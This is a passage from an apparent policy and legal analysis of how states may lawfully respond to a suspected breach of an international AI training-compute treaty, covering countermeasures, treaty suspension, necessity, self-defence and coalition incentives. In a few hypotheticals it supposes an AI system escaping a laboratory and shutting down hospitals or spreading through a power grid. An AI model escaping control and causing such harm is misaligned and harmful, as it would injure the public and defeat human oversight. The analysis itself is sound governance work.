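Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, members should first try to settle doubts between themselves whenever possible. If the complaining state goes through the Executive Council instead, the council must tell every member about the request. In the MIRI draft, a complaint goes to the accused state and to the agreement's council and director-general at the same time, so there is no private stage, but the complaining state can always telephone the accused state first. The United States and China could use the incident channel they announced in September 2026, if they decide that a suspected violation counts as an incident.

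A private question does less harm if A is wrong. It lets B close down a company's illegal cluster without being publicly humiliated, and A does not have to reveal how it found the site. Public accusations are hard to take back. The United States, for example, never withdrew its charge over yellow rain. But a private question warns B and nobody else. President Kennedy had a similar worry in October 1962, when American aircraft photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days, said nothing about it when he met the Soviet foreign minister, and then announced it together with a naval blockade. The settlement still depended on a private channel, through which he promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

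In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's confidential commission and accused the Soviet Union publicly a few months later. Soviet officials insisted the radar was for tracking objects in space. They admitted the violation only in October 1989, under a new leadership that wanted better relations, so it is hard to attribute the admission to either the private complaint or the public one. The delay did little damage, because the radar was unfinished and could not be moved.

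State A should probably send B a private message with a short deadline, then accuse B publicly if B gives no useful answer. A should have satellites watching the site well before it sends the message, so that it can tell whether more lorries leave afterwards.

### The first week

Suppose the treaty between A and B copies the MIRI draft's limits and procedure, and B starts its run at 9 a.m. on Monday, just as A's message arrives.

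- **Monday.** A's foreign minister telephones B's and then sends a confidential note. It names the site, cites the limit on unmonitored chips, and demands that B stop any training there and admit inspectors. It warns that A will otherwise withhold chips it has promised, and offers talks. That covers all of Article 52's steps. A sends the required copies to the council and director-general and stops licensing other chips. B's run passes 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for approval, after 33 minutes.
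- **Tuesday.** At 9 p.m., as the 36 hours run out, B replies that the building is a cryptocurrency mine. The run is at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A asks for import papers for the mining machines and records of the coins they have earned, which a real mine could produce easily.
- **Wednesday.** At about 4.30 p.m. the run crosses 10^24. Nothing changes that a satellite could see.
- **Thursday and Friday.** B promises a full answer by the deadline. A shows its evidence to a few friendly governments.
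- **Saturday.** At 9 a.m. B's five days are up. It sends photographs of one hall full of mining machines and no records. The run is at 2.2 × 10^24. A asks the council for an inspection.
- **Sunday.** If the council agreed at once, the inspectors get in at 9 a.m., with the run at 2.6 × 10^24. If it is still debating, A accuses B in public and may begin to withhold the promised chips, at its own risk if the building really is a mine.

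A could have done better by requesting the inspection on Monday, along with its questions. The draft allows a challenge inspection on "credible information" and does not seem to require a party to wait for an explanation first. If the council had agreed by 9 p.m., inspectors would have been inside on Tuesday evening, with the run about two-thirds of the way to the ceiling. The council might not accept a 30% suspicion as credible, but the draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If A used all of them on sites that each had a 30% chance of hiding a cluster, it could expect to find about six.

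A notice sent under the Vienna Convention on that first Monday would normally still have 12 weeks to run at the end of that week.

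## The legal grounds for a response

By the end of that first week, State A has photographs of a hall full of mining machines but no records, and State B may have broken the treaty. A's options now depend on what it has promised B. A needs a legal ground only for a response that would break one of its duties. The four possible grounds are material breach of the treaty, countermeasures, necessity and self-defence. They are listed roughly in order of how much each allows, and the later ones are hard to satisfy.

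### Retorsion and political promises

For retorsion, A only has to check that it doesn't owe B what it wants to withhold. *Countermeasures*, a chapter from a UN collection of the International Law Commission's articles, commentary and related rulings, gives embargoes, limiting diplomatic contact and ending voluntary aid as examples of retorsion. So A could leave AI talks or expel some of B's diplomats.

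The check has to cover every treaty between the two countries. If both belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), its rules generally forbid export bans, so refusing to license chips may break them. A would then rely on the WTO's exception for essential security interests. When China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, the United States replied that trade panels may not judge national security matters, though WTO panels have claimed some power to do so since 2019. Dias (2024) treats such built-in exceptions as a separate kind of response in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, a Chatham House paper. Dias also notes that governments rarely call their countermeasures by that name, which makes it hard to tell which ground they are using.

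If the agreement is only political, a breach gives A no right to go beyond retorsion. A countermeasure is lawful only in response to an unlawful act, and breaking a political commitment isn't one. Suppose A and B had announced that they would keep training below 10^24 FLOP. If B then trained a model with ten times that much compute, A would still have to deliver any chips that a trade treaty obliged it to supply. A could drop its own announced limit, since that isn't binding either.

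The title of a document does not settle whether it is binding. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever they call it. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. In 1974 the court had held that France was bound by its public announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The American and Chinese announcements of September 2026 are probably too vague to be binding.

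B's conduct might still break some other rule. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory in B and shut down hospitals in A, B might have breached its general duty to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. A could take countermeasures over that breach, whether or not the two governments had an agreement about AI.

### Suspending or ending the treaty

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets a party respond to another party's *material breach* by suspending or ending the treaty. A material breach is either a rejection of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A training run above 10^24 FLOP would easily qualify. The undeclared cluster probably would too, because nobody could check the ceiling if states could hide chips. Submitting a chip register a week late would not be a material breach.

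If A and B are the only parties, A may suspend or end all or part of the treaty. A treaty with more parties has separate rules:

- All the other parties, if they agree unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either with B alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and B.
- If the breach "radically changes the position of every party", any party except B may suspend the treaty for itself.

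The International Law Commission, which drafted the convention, wrote the last of these rules with disarmament treaties in mind, because one state's secret rearmament may endanger every other state that stays disarmed. A ceiling on AI training is similar if Scher and colleagues are right that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. But no single party can end a multilateral treaty under Article 60, so A would need a withdrawal clause to leave it.

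The breach must also be of the same treaty. In the Danube dams case, the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia's breaches of other rules of international law did not entitle Hungary to end the dam treaty, although they might justify countermeasures. So B's cheating on a fisheries treaty would not entitle A to suspend an AI agreement.

While a suspension lasts, A must do nothing that would prevent the treaty from resuming, such as destroying the records that inspectors would need to start work again. Suspension also leaves B responsible for what it has done. The main drawback is the three months' notice.

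### From reprisals to countermeasures

States used to answer breaches with reprisals, which could include armed attacks. In October 1914, when Germany and Portugal were not at war, Portuguese troops killed a German official and two officers at a meeting that went wrong at Naulilaa, a border post in Angola. German troops from the neighbouring colony attacked several Portuguese posts in return. In 1928 arbitrators ruled that the attacks were unlawful. They accepted that armed reprisals could be legal in principle, but found that the killings resulted from a misunderstanding and that Portugal had not breached international law. They also found that Germany had not first demanded redress and that its response was out of all proportion to the killings.

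The UN Charter of 1945 also removed the legal basis for armed reprisals by banning the threat or use of force between states, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. When British aircraft bombed a fort in Yemen in 1964 after attacks on British-protected territory, the Council condemned reprisals as incompatible with the UN's purposes. In 1970 the General Assembly declared that states must refrain from "acts of reprisal involving the use of force". The International Law Commission's commentary cites seven Security Council resolutions between 1956 and 2000 in support of the ban on armed reprisals.

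Governments still carry out strikes that look like reprisals, though they usually call them self-defence. In April 2017 the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a nerve-gas attack that violated the Chemical Weapons Convention. It named no legal ground under the UN Charter, but many of its allies approved. A government may therefore escape serious consequences for using force to punish an arms-control breach, but that doesn't make the force lawful.

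The non-violent part of the old law survives as the law of countermeasures. *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (2024), published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), traces the term to the 1978 air-traffic arbitration between the United States and France. The International Court of Justice adopted it in 1980, in the case over Iran's seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. The United States had responded to the seizure with measures that included freezing Iranian assets.

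### The conditions for a countermeasure

If state A wants to withhold chips that it has promised state B by treaty, it has to give notice, keep the response proportionate, and meet the conditions in Articles 49 and 50 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility.

B must already have committed an unlawful act. If A's agents report that B plans a forbidden run next month and the treaty bans only the run itself, A must wait for it to begin. The run could then finish in 2.3 days. The MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored clusters avoids much of this problem, because B breaches the treaty as soon as it assembles one.

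A must also be trying to make B stop the breach or repair the harm. Punishment and commercial advantage are not lawful purposes. In 2002 Mexico introduced a 20% tax on soft drinks that contained sweeteners other than cane sugar, which hurt American makers of corn syrup. It defended the tax as a countermeasure against American breaches of the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In 2007 arbitrators found that Mexico had not imposed the tax to induce compliance, and they awarded two of the companies about $33.5 million. The United States could face a similar difficulty over chips. In 2022 its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. If the United States later withheld promised chips from China and called this a countermeasure, China would cite his statement as evidence that the aim was to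 keep that lead.

Article 49 excuses A's conduct only towards B. A's measure may cost companies in other countries some business, but A may not break duties that it owes to those countries. In an AI treaty with many parties, A owes its compliance with the training ceiling to all of them. So if B trains a forbidden model, A cannot train one too and justify it as a countermeasure. A would have to suspend the treaty under Article 60. A also could not expel inspectors who work for an international body, because it owes the duty to admit them to that body and not to B.

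Companies from B may also have their own rights. In 2008 another tribunal, hearing a claim by Corn Products International about the same Mexican tax, held that NAFTA gave investors rights separate from those of their governments. Even a valid countermeasure against the United States would therefore not have excused the harm to the company. The arbitrators in the 2007 case had taken the opposite view. If A freezes the accounts of a cloud company from B and an investment treaty protects that company, A could still have to compensate it even if the freeze is a lawful countermeasure against B.

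Countermeasures are temporary, and A should choose ones that it can undo "as far as possible". A can deliver withheld chips later, but if it stops giving B advance notice of its own training runs, it cannot make up for that afterwards, because notice is useless once a run has finished. The commentary in *Countermeasures* accepts such losses when A has no better choice, but warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. On Dias's fairly loose reading of the rule, if several measures would work and at least one is reversible, A must pick a reversible one, but it need not look for the most reversible. Confiscating B's money might be lawful on this reading, because A could pay it back, though a freeze is much easier to defend.

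Article 50 lists the obligations that A must respect whatever B has done. They include:

- the ban on the threat or use of force;
- fundamental human rights;
- humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals, such as those protecting prisoners of war;
- other rules from which no state may depart, even by treaty;
- procedures for settling the dispute;
- the inviolability of diplomats, embassies and their archives.

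The ban on force has the most important consequences. In 2000, patrol boats from Suriname ordered a drilling vessel out of waters that Guyana also claimed. The vessel belonged to an oil company working for Guyana, and Suriname later called its action a countermeasure. In 2007, a tribunal ruled that the order was a threat of force and that no countermeasure may involve force. Likewise, A cannot threaten to bomb B's data centre and justify the threat as a countermeasure.

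Human rights could limit A's freedom to cut off cloud services if hospitals in B depend on them. A must also keep taking part in the treaty's dispute procedure. In the MIRI draft, that procedure includes challenge inspections, so A probably could not refuse one at its own sites as a countermeasure. A may send B's ambassador home, but it may not search the embassy for papers about the chips.

Governments do not all accept these conditions as binding law. Bodansky and Crook, in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, note that the General Assembly merely commended the articles to governments in December 2001 and left open whether to adopt them. According to Dias, Brazil and Uruguay were among the few states that denied on legal grounds that countermeasures were allowed at all. Other developing countries disliked countermeasures for favouring powerful states. Objections to the conditions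 were more widespread. Bahrain pointed out in 1992 that the commission itself disagreed about several of them. The Czech Republic and Ireland suggested that some of the procedural conditions were new law, and Singapore wanted to leave some out. The United States accepted necessity and proportionality but found customary law on the rest "far from clear".

The American doubts matter most because the United States would be a likely party to any serious AI agreement. If it held back promised chips without notice, it could argue that no binding rule required notice, but tribunals would probably disagree. In the 2007 Mexican case, for instance, the arbitrators treated the conditions the court set in the Danube case, as confirmed by the articles, as authoritative.

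### Necessity and self-defence

Necessity can excuse A even if B has done nothing wrong. A must show that breaking its obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and that doing so will not seriously damage an essential interest of B or of the world at large. A cannot use this excuse if it helped to create the danger, and necessity never excuses aggression. A may still have to compensate B.

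In March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began spilling oil. After other methods had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no government protested. Britain offered no legal justification, but the International Law Commission treats the episode as an example of necessity.

Hungary had less success. In 1989 it stopped work on its part of the Danube dams because it feared for the environment and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice accepted in 1997 that necessity is part of international law, but found that Hungary had other ways of dealing with the danger and had not proved that it was real and imminent. Hungary had also contributed to the situation by asking first to slow the project down and later to speed it up.

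A training run looks more like Hungary's case than Britain's. The peril must be more than possible, and experts disagree about whether a given run could lead to catastrophe. The court did say that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain enough to happen. But a state that has spent years racing to build the same technology would struggle to argue that it had not contributed to the danger. Necessity would be more convincing once something had gone wrong. If an AI system that had escaped from B were spreading through A's power grid, A could probably cut a data link it had promised to keep open.

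Self-defence is the only ground on which A could use force without the Security Council's permission. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". The response must be necessary and proportionate, and A must report it to the Council. Many governments also claim a right to act just before an attack begins. They often cite the American protest after British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada, in 1837. Secretary of State Daniel Webster demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

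Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense, but using one to crash aircraft could be. *Non-Forcible Measures and the Law of Self-Defence* argues that when a state is under armed attack, self-defence can also justify peaceful measures that would otherwise be unlawful. If that is right, A could stop promised chip deliveries immediately after such an attack, without the demand and notice that countermeasures require.

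### Which ground each response needs

Disabling chips remotely is the hardest response to classify, because governments disagree about when entering another country's computers is unlawful. Lawfare, an American publication on national-security law, describes a group led by France and the African Union that considers any unauthorised access a violation, whatever its effects. On that view, A needs a legal ground even to switch off B's chips for an hour. Britain does not accept that unauthorised access is unlawful in itself, but it might still regard a shutdown as illegal interference in B's affairs.

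Lawyers have also debated whether a countermeasure may stop a breach directly or only put pressure on the state responsible. Article 49 describes countermeasures as a way to "induce" compliance, whereas switching off the chips in a forbidden run would simply end the run. Dias argues that direct action can qualify because it can also get a state to comply, and is sometimes the only way to do so.

| A's response | Ground it needs | Complications |
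|---|---|---|
| Ending talks | Retorsion | A must still take part in any dispute procedure that the treaty sets up |
| Refusing chips | Retorsion if A never promised them; a countermeasure if it did | Between WTO members, A may need the security exception |
| Halting inspections of its own sites | A countermeasure if the inspectors come from B under a treaty between the two; otherwise suspension under Article 60 | A probably cannot refuse an inspection that is part of the dispute procedure |
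| Freezing assets | Retorsion if no treaty or immunity protects them; otherwise a countermeasure | Central-bank reserves normally have immunity, and companies may have rights of their own |
| Disabling chips remotely | Usually a countermeasure; none if B agreed to it in the treaty | Physical damage might count as force, which no countermeasure can excuse |
| Training above the ceiling itself | Suspension under Article 60; in a treaty between the two alone, perhaps a countermeasure | A cannot undo the run, though it could delete the model |

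### Responding to a breach that never happened

If A holds back promised chips and B's building turns out to be a cryptocurrency mine, A has broken its treaty with B. The commission says that a state acts "at its peril" when it relies on its own view of the facts, so an honest mistake is no defence. Some writers suggest that good faith might reduce what A owes. B could respond to the breach with countermeasures against A.

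A can also lose when it is right, if it cannot prove its case. In the Corn Products arbitration, the tribunal rejected Mexico's defence because it could not decide whether the United States, which was not a party, had broken NAFTA. A might face the same result if its best evidence came from a spy whom it could not expose.

To see how this affects the choice of measure, suppose A has promised B 2,000 H100s and can also remotely lock chips in B's declared data centres. An H100 costs about $2 an hour to rent and about $31,000 to buy. If B is innocent, A pays to rent replacements for the chips it delayed or locked, and to buy replacements for any it destroyed. The last two columns multiply that cost by the chance that A is wrong, using the 30% and 77% estimates from the earlier calculation.

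| A's response | Bill if B is innocent | Expected bill at a 30% chance of a breach | Expected bill at 77% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop licensing chips that it never promised | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Hold back the 2,000 promised chips for 30 days | $2.9 million | $2.0 million | $0.7 million |
| Lock 10,000 of B's chips for 30 days | $14.4 million | $10.1 million | $3.3 million |
| Permanently disable the same 10,000 chips | $310 million | $217 million | $71 million |

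A real bill would include other losses, such as customers who left B's data centres, but reversible measures would still be far cheaper. Permanent damage would probably be unlawful even if B were guilty, since A could have locked the chips instead. At 30%, A should stick to retorsion. At 77%, briefly withholding the promised chips becomes a reasonable risk, especially if the alternative is to let B keep training. If B has refused an inspection, A can rely on that breach instead and limit its response to what the refusal justifies.

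### Replacing the general rules

States can write their own rules on breach into a treaty, and under Article 55 of the commission's articles those rules take priority over the general law. A WTO member, for example, must get the organisation's authorisation before it suspends trade concessions in retaliation, and the European Union's treaties rule out countermeasures between members.

The MIRI draft mostly widens the responses that general law allows. Once its Executive Council finds a violation, the Council can order the offender to accept more monitoring or give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. A party may also take Protective Actions on its own as a last resort, if it has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement or is about to.

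The draft would let A act on credible evidence of a breach, even if A turned out to be wrong or the breach had not yet happened, as long as its action was necessary and proportionate. The other parties, including B, would promise not to retaliate against an action that met the draft's requirements. A would have to publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop, and the council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will follow a violation.

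The parties could allow for the partial penalties that Baker and colleagues suggest. For example, they might agree that an unexplained gap of 1,000 chips in a country's register would delay its next delivery by a month, even if no one could prove that the country had hidden the chips.

Another proposal would have each party hold keys to the others' AI infrastructure, so that it could halt their AI development by withholding its key. A party that did so under the treaty's terms would break no duty, so it would not need to justify the act as a countermeasure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, calls this the favourable case but assumes that it will not be available. Finke expects that without it, great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

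A treaty cannot authorise aggression, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The MIRI draft bases its Protective Actions on the right of self-defence and says that this may require pre-emptive action, but two states cannot expand that right for all other states by agreeing to interpret it more broadly. The draft would also allow Protective Actions against countries that never joined the treaty and so have not consented to its terms.

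A treaty that has its own procedure can also leave it unclear whether the general law still applies alongside it. Under the MIRI draft, disputes go to the council, which may call for sanctions. Parties should also try trade and asset restrictions before taking Protective Actions, but the draft doesn't specify whether these restrictions need the council's approval. If A held back promised chips on its own initiative, B could argue that A should have gone to the council first.

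## Which states may respond

State A would rather not confront State B alone, so if their treaty has other parties, A will want them to withhold things from B too. Any state may protest or use retorsion, but only a state that B has *injured*, in the legal sense, clearly has the right to take countermeasures.

### Who counts as injured

In the simplest case under Article 42 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state is injured when the offender owed it the broken duty individually. In a treaty between two parties, the injured state is always the other party. In June 2023, for example, the United States announced countermeasures against Russia for violating New START, their bilateral treaty on nuclear weapons. A treaty with many parties can also contain individual duties, such as a promise to admit a particular state's inspectors.

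A state may instead owe a duty to a whole group. A breach then injures any member that it "specially affects", as an oil spill on the high seas affects the countries whose beaches it reaches. If a model from B's forbidden run shut down hospitals in A, A would be specially affected. A breach injures every other member if it radically changes the position of all of them, a test borrowed from the rule on suspending treaties. Besides disarmament, the commission gives the Antarctic Treaty as an example. If one party claimed a piece of unclaimed Antarctica, all the others would be injured, even if none of them lost any money.

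Whether a ceiling on AI training works in the same way depends partly on why states accept it. If state A limits its training only because its rivals do, a secret run by state B removes A's reason for complying, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty. But if A believes that any large enough run endangers everyone, its own restraint is still useful after B cheats, because two dangerous projects are worse than one. In that case the ceiling is more like a pollution treaty. Governments would probably sign for both reasons, but the comparison with disarmament seems better, since few would keep to the ceiling for long while a rival ignored it.

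The size of the breach also matters, because the commission wanted to keep this category narrow. B's 10,000 chips could pass the ceiling in days, so every party could probably claim to be injured. An unmonitored cluster of 20 chips would also break the treaty, but it would need more than three years to reach 10^24 FLOP and would hardly change anyone's position. The parties could avoid the argument by writing into the treaty that certain breaches injure all of them. Each injured state may then act without the others' permission.

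### What the other parties may demand

Article 48 covers parties that are not injured but belong to a group with a shared interest in the duty that was breached. They may demand that the offender stop, promise not to repeat the breach, and repair the harm to the injured state or to the people whom the duty protects. They cannot claim compensation for themselves. In 1923 Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany for refusing to let the ship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. Japan had no stake in the voyage and asked only for a declaration that Germany was in the wrong, while France won damages for the company operating the ship. In 2022 the International Court of Justice let The Gambia sue Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over its treatment of the Rohingya, although The Gambia was not specially affected.

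A training ceiling that protects all its parties should easily meet this test. If the treaty gave the court jurisdiction, a small country with no AI industry could therefore take B there. It is much less clear whether that country could also pressure B by breaking a promise to it.

In 2000 the commission's draft would have let uninjured states take countermeasures at an injured state's request, or in response to serious breaches of duties owed to the whole world. Jackson and Paddeu, in *The Countermeasures of Others*, count at least 35 states that addressed such countermeasures in the UN debates of 2000 and 2001, including six in favour, 13 against and ten that were cautious. The commission replaced the proposal with Article 54, which preserves these states' right to take "lawful measures" but leaves open whether those include countermeasures.

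### Practice without legal reasons

The answer therefore depends on customary law, which forms when states generally act in a certain way because they believe the law permits or requires it. States have acted many times. The commission listed six episodes up to 2001, including the trade sanctions that European countries, Australia, Canada and New Zealand imposed on Argentina after it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. Since then governments have restricted trade, flights or bank accounts over the conduct of Syria, Libya, Belarus and Russia, among others.

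Evidence of the legal belief is scarcer. In 1998 Britain wanted to stop Yugoslav flights because of the repression in Kosovo, but an air agreement required a year's notice. The government first planned to give notice, then banned the flights immediately, saying that President Milošević had forfeited the notice period "on moral and political grounds". When the United States suspended a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe over Russia's war in Ukraine, it cited a fundamental change of circumstances instead of calling the suspension a countermeasure.

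Martin Dawidowicz and Christian Tams infer the missing belief from the conduct, because governments that break a duty to enforce international law presumably think they are allowed to. Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, replies that many sanctions break no duty, so they are not evidence of a right to break one. Hofer also notes that a few Western governments and the EU account for most of the practice, and that several of them declined to support the rule when the commission proposed it. Hofer's objection is more convincing, particularly since sanctioning states have had chances to argue in court that they have this right and have relied on treaty exceptions instead.

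The Russian central bank's money has been the hardest test. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of it, most of it at Euroclear, a Belgian financial company. Some lawyers think the freeze itself violated Russia's immunity, while others think immunity protects state property only from courts. Confiscation would be harder to defend because it is permanent. The EU has so far used only the profits from the frozen assets, which also back about $50 billion in loans to Ukraine that the G7 countries agreed in 2024. In December 2025 EU leaders considered a loan to Ukraine based on the assets themselves, but decided to borrow €90 billion on the markets instead.

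The scholar Ingrid Brunk takes this restraint as a sign that governments believe the law forbids confiscation. But governments also feared Russian retaliation and the effect on investors, so their restraint is weak evidence of what they believe about the law. The EU has moved a little towards a legal argument. According to the Chatham House paper, the EU's diplomatic service concluded that the sanctions on Russia were lawful countermeasures in the general interest, and EU governments then added a passage on breaches of fundamental rules to a decision renewing the sanctions.

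### Where governments stand

Recent statements are few, and most concern cyber operations. The GCSP report found that only ten of about 33 national positions on cyber operations mentioned countermeasures by uninjured states.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| Estonia | Said in 2019 that other states may take countermeasures to support the victim of a cyber operation |
| Ireland, Poland | Accept them, especially against breaches of peremptory rules, from which no state may depart even by treaty |
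| Netherlands | Has accepted them for serious breaches of peremptory rules since April 2024 |
| United Kingdom | Warned during the drafting that they could destabilise treaties; said in 2022 that states could consider how the law might accommodate an injured state's call for help |
| Israel | Said in 2000 that the draft went beyond existing law and could be destabilising |
| France | Says that collective countermeasures are not authorised |
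| Canada | Said in 2022 that it did not see enough practice or legal belief to support them in cyberspace |
| China | Called for deletion of the draft article in 2000, as a possible pretext for power politics, and still objects |

The United States avoids the question of whether uninjured states may respond. Hofer reports that it claims to be an injured state itself, because Russia's invasion harmed the allies who paid for Ukraine's defence. American officials could make a similar claim about almost any serious breach of an AI treaty.

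Hofer concludes that customary law does not yet permit countermeasures by uninjured states but may be shifting. The GCSP report, written by Chinese and European lawyers, likewise concludes that it is sounder to assume they are not permitted. An AI treaty is also a poor case for extending the law, because much of the support for such countermeasures concerns aggression and other breaches of peremptory rules, and a limit on FLOP is not a peremptory rule. An uninjured party should therefore plan on retorsion only.

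### Helping the injured state

A state that wants to help an injured state can act in its own right, assist the injured state's countermeasure, or act on that state's behalf. The helping state may lawfully act in its own right if it is injured too. Several injured states may coordinate their measures, but even if they announce them jointly, each needs its own legal ground and bears the risk of being wrong about the facts.

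An uninjured state can probably help A lawfully, provided that A's countermeasure is lawful and the help itself breaks no promise to B. It could give A satellite pictures, money or engineers. If A's measure is unlawful, for example because A never asked B to stop, the helper shares responsibility if it knew this, contributed significantly, and had the same duty towards B. The Chatham House paper advises a helper to check how A will use the help and to keep checking. Jackson and Paddeu find it plausible that such assistance is lawful, but they note that the justification arises from the wrong done to the injured state, so it's not obvious that a helper can share it.

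Acting on A's behalf means taking a measure that A would be entitled to take but the helper would not. Estonia and Costa Rica support this, and it would help a small country that has a good claim but nothing to withhold. The usual analogy is with collective self-defence, in which a state under armed attack may ask others to fight alongside it. Jackson and Paddeu reject the analogy and find no basis for these "proxy countermeasures" in current law.

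Whether a state is assisting A or acting against B itself can depend on who carries out the measure. Suppose a chip-making country holds codes that can lock the chips in B's data centres. If it gives the codes to A and A locks the chips, the country has assisted A. If the country locks them itself at A's request, it has interfered with B's computers and needs its own justification.

### Who pays for a joint response

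A joint response usually has more effect than one by A alone, because B has fewer other places to buy what it needs. It also looks less like one rival's attempt to gain an advantage. But every participant loses trade, and a state can free-ride by staying out, since it benefits just as much from B's compliance.

Suppose five states each value B's compliance at $10 billion. Joining a trade cut-off costs a state $2 billion and raises the chance that B gives in by 10 percentage points.

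| States that join | Chance that B gives in | Expected gain for each that joins | Expected gain for each that stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | $0 |
| One | 10% | –$1 billion | $1 billion |
| Four | 40% | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| All five | 50% | $3 billion | – |

All five states do better if they act together than if nobody acts. But each state gains $1 billion more by staying out, whatever the others do, so without some arrangement nobody joins. They could solve this if each promised to join only if all the others did, because each would then be choosing between $3 billion and nothing. A state that valued B's compliance at more than $20 billion would act alone, and the others would probably let it.

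Real cut-offs are less regular than this. If one remaining supplier can meet all of B's needs, four participants may achieve almost nothing. That supplier also profits from staying out, since it takes over the others' sales.

In March 2022, 141 countries voted in the UN General Assembly to deplore Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but only a minority imposed sanctions. Some governments thought talks would work better, so free-riding explains only part of the gap. The burden can also fall unevenly within a coalition. Belgium resisted using the frozen Russian money partly because Euroclear, which held much of it, is based there, and it wanted the other EU members to share the risk of lawsuits and retaliation. If an AI agreement relies on a few countries that make chips or host data centres, those countries will probably also ask the other members to share their risks.

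### A breach by one of the two leading states

If the United States or China broke an AI agreement, the other would almost certainly be injured, so the dispute over Article 54 would hardly matter to either. The injured state would not need many allies to respond lawfully, but no coalition could clearly overpower the violator. Some American allies make equipment that the American chip industry depends on, but they also depend on American military protection and might be reluctant to withhold the equipment. China's neighbours trade heavily with China.

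Smaller parties might contribute more as judges of the evidence. The United States and China could dismiss each other's accusations as propaganda, but either would find it harder to dismiss the same finding from ten governments with no stake in the AI race. Such a finding might affect which countries kept cooperating with the violator, though it would not force the violator to stop.

A rule that let every party respond to every breach would also favour powerful states. Tanzania told the UN in 2000 that countermeasures were a threat to small and weak states. Mongolia, speaking as a small state, took the opposite view a year later and regretted that the commission had dropped collective action. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China could use such a rule against a medium-sized country far more easily than that country could use it against them, but without a coalition the medium-sized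 country would have almost no leverage.

### A state that never joined

A treaty does not bind a state that has not agreed to it. If a country outside the agreement trained a model with 10^25 FLOP, it would not breach the agreement or injure any state in the legal sense. The parties could refuse to sell it chips they had never promised, or offer it benefits for joining. They could take countermeasures only if it had broken another duty, such as the duty to prevent serious harm to other states. The Security Council could order it to stop, unless a permanent member vetoed the order.

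By the same principle, a non-party normally has no claim under the treaty when B breaches it, though the non-party can protest and withdraw favours.

A state outside the agreement can also undermine a response without breaking the law. The rule on assisting a wrongful act applies only to a state that has the same duty as the wrongdoer. An outside state could therefore sell B the chips for a forbidden cluster, knowing what they were for, and probably not be responsible for B's breach, although a party that did the same would be.

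### What A's friends may do

Suppose the treaty between A and B also includes State C, which is A's ally, and State D, which makes chips. State E also makes chips but never joined. Under separate treaties, C has promised B's universities time on its supercomputers, and D has promised B 5,000 H100s this year. E has promised B nothing.

Their options depend on which breach A can prove. The undeclared cluster probably injures every party, but a refused inspection may injure only A if B owed the inspection to A individually.

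| State | If A proves the cluster | If A proves only the refused inspection |
|---|---|---|
| C, the ally | May withhold the supercomputer time | Must provide the supercomputer time, but may give A satellite pictures and cancel optional cooperation |
| D, the chip-producing party | May withhold the 5,000 chips | Must deliver the 5,000 chips, but may refuse to sell more and may give A its sales records |
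| E, the outsider | May refuse to sell chips | May refuse to sell chips |

C and D must each make their own demand on B and judge the evidence for themselves. If B turns out to be innocent, D owes it compensation for the late chips, even if D relied on A's intelligence. D might reasonably ask A in advance to cover this compensation.

D also has the most to lose if A is right. Its 5,000 chips are worth about $155 million, and A could remove much of D's reason to stay out by offering to buy them. E is harder to deal with, because it could sell B replacements at a higher price. A could outbid B for E's chips or stop selling E things it had never promised, but could not lawfully take countermeasures against E for supplying B.

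## How strong the response should be

Once State A and its friends know which of them may respond, they have to decide how strongly to respond to State B. The law of countermeasures forbids a response disproportionate to the injury. To deter further cheating, though, the response must at least remove what B gained by cheating. Otherwise B has a reason to cheat again, and other governments that are watching have a reason to cheat too. In some cases, the strongest countermeasure that A may lawfully take is too weak to deter cheating.

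### The legal ceiling

Under Article 51 of the International Law Commission's articles, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question. The commission's commentary, in the United Nations' *Article 51. Proportionality*, treats this limit as partly separate from what it would take to make B comply, so A cannot keep raising the pressure until B gives in. The limit does not apply to retorsion.

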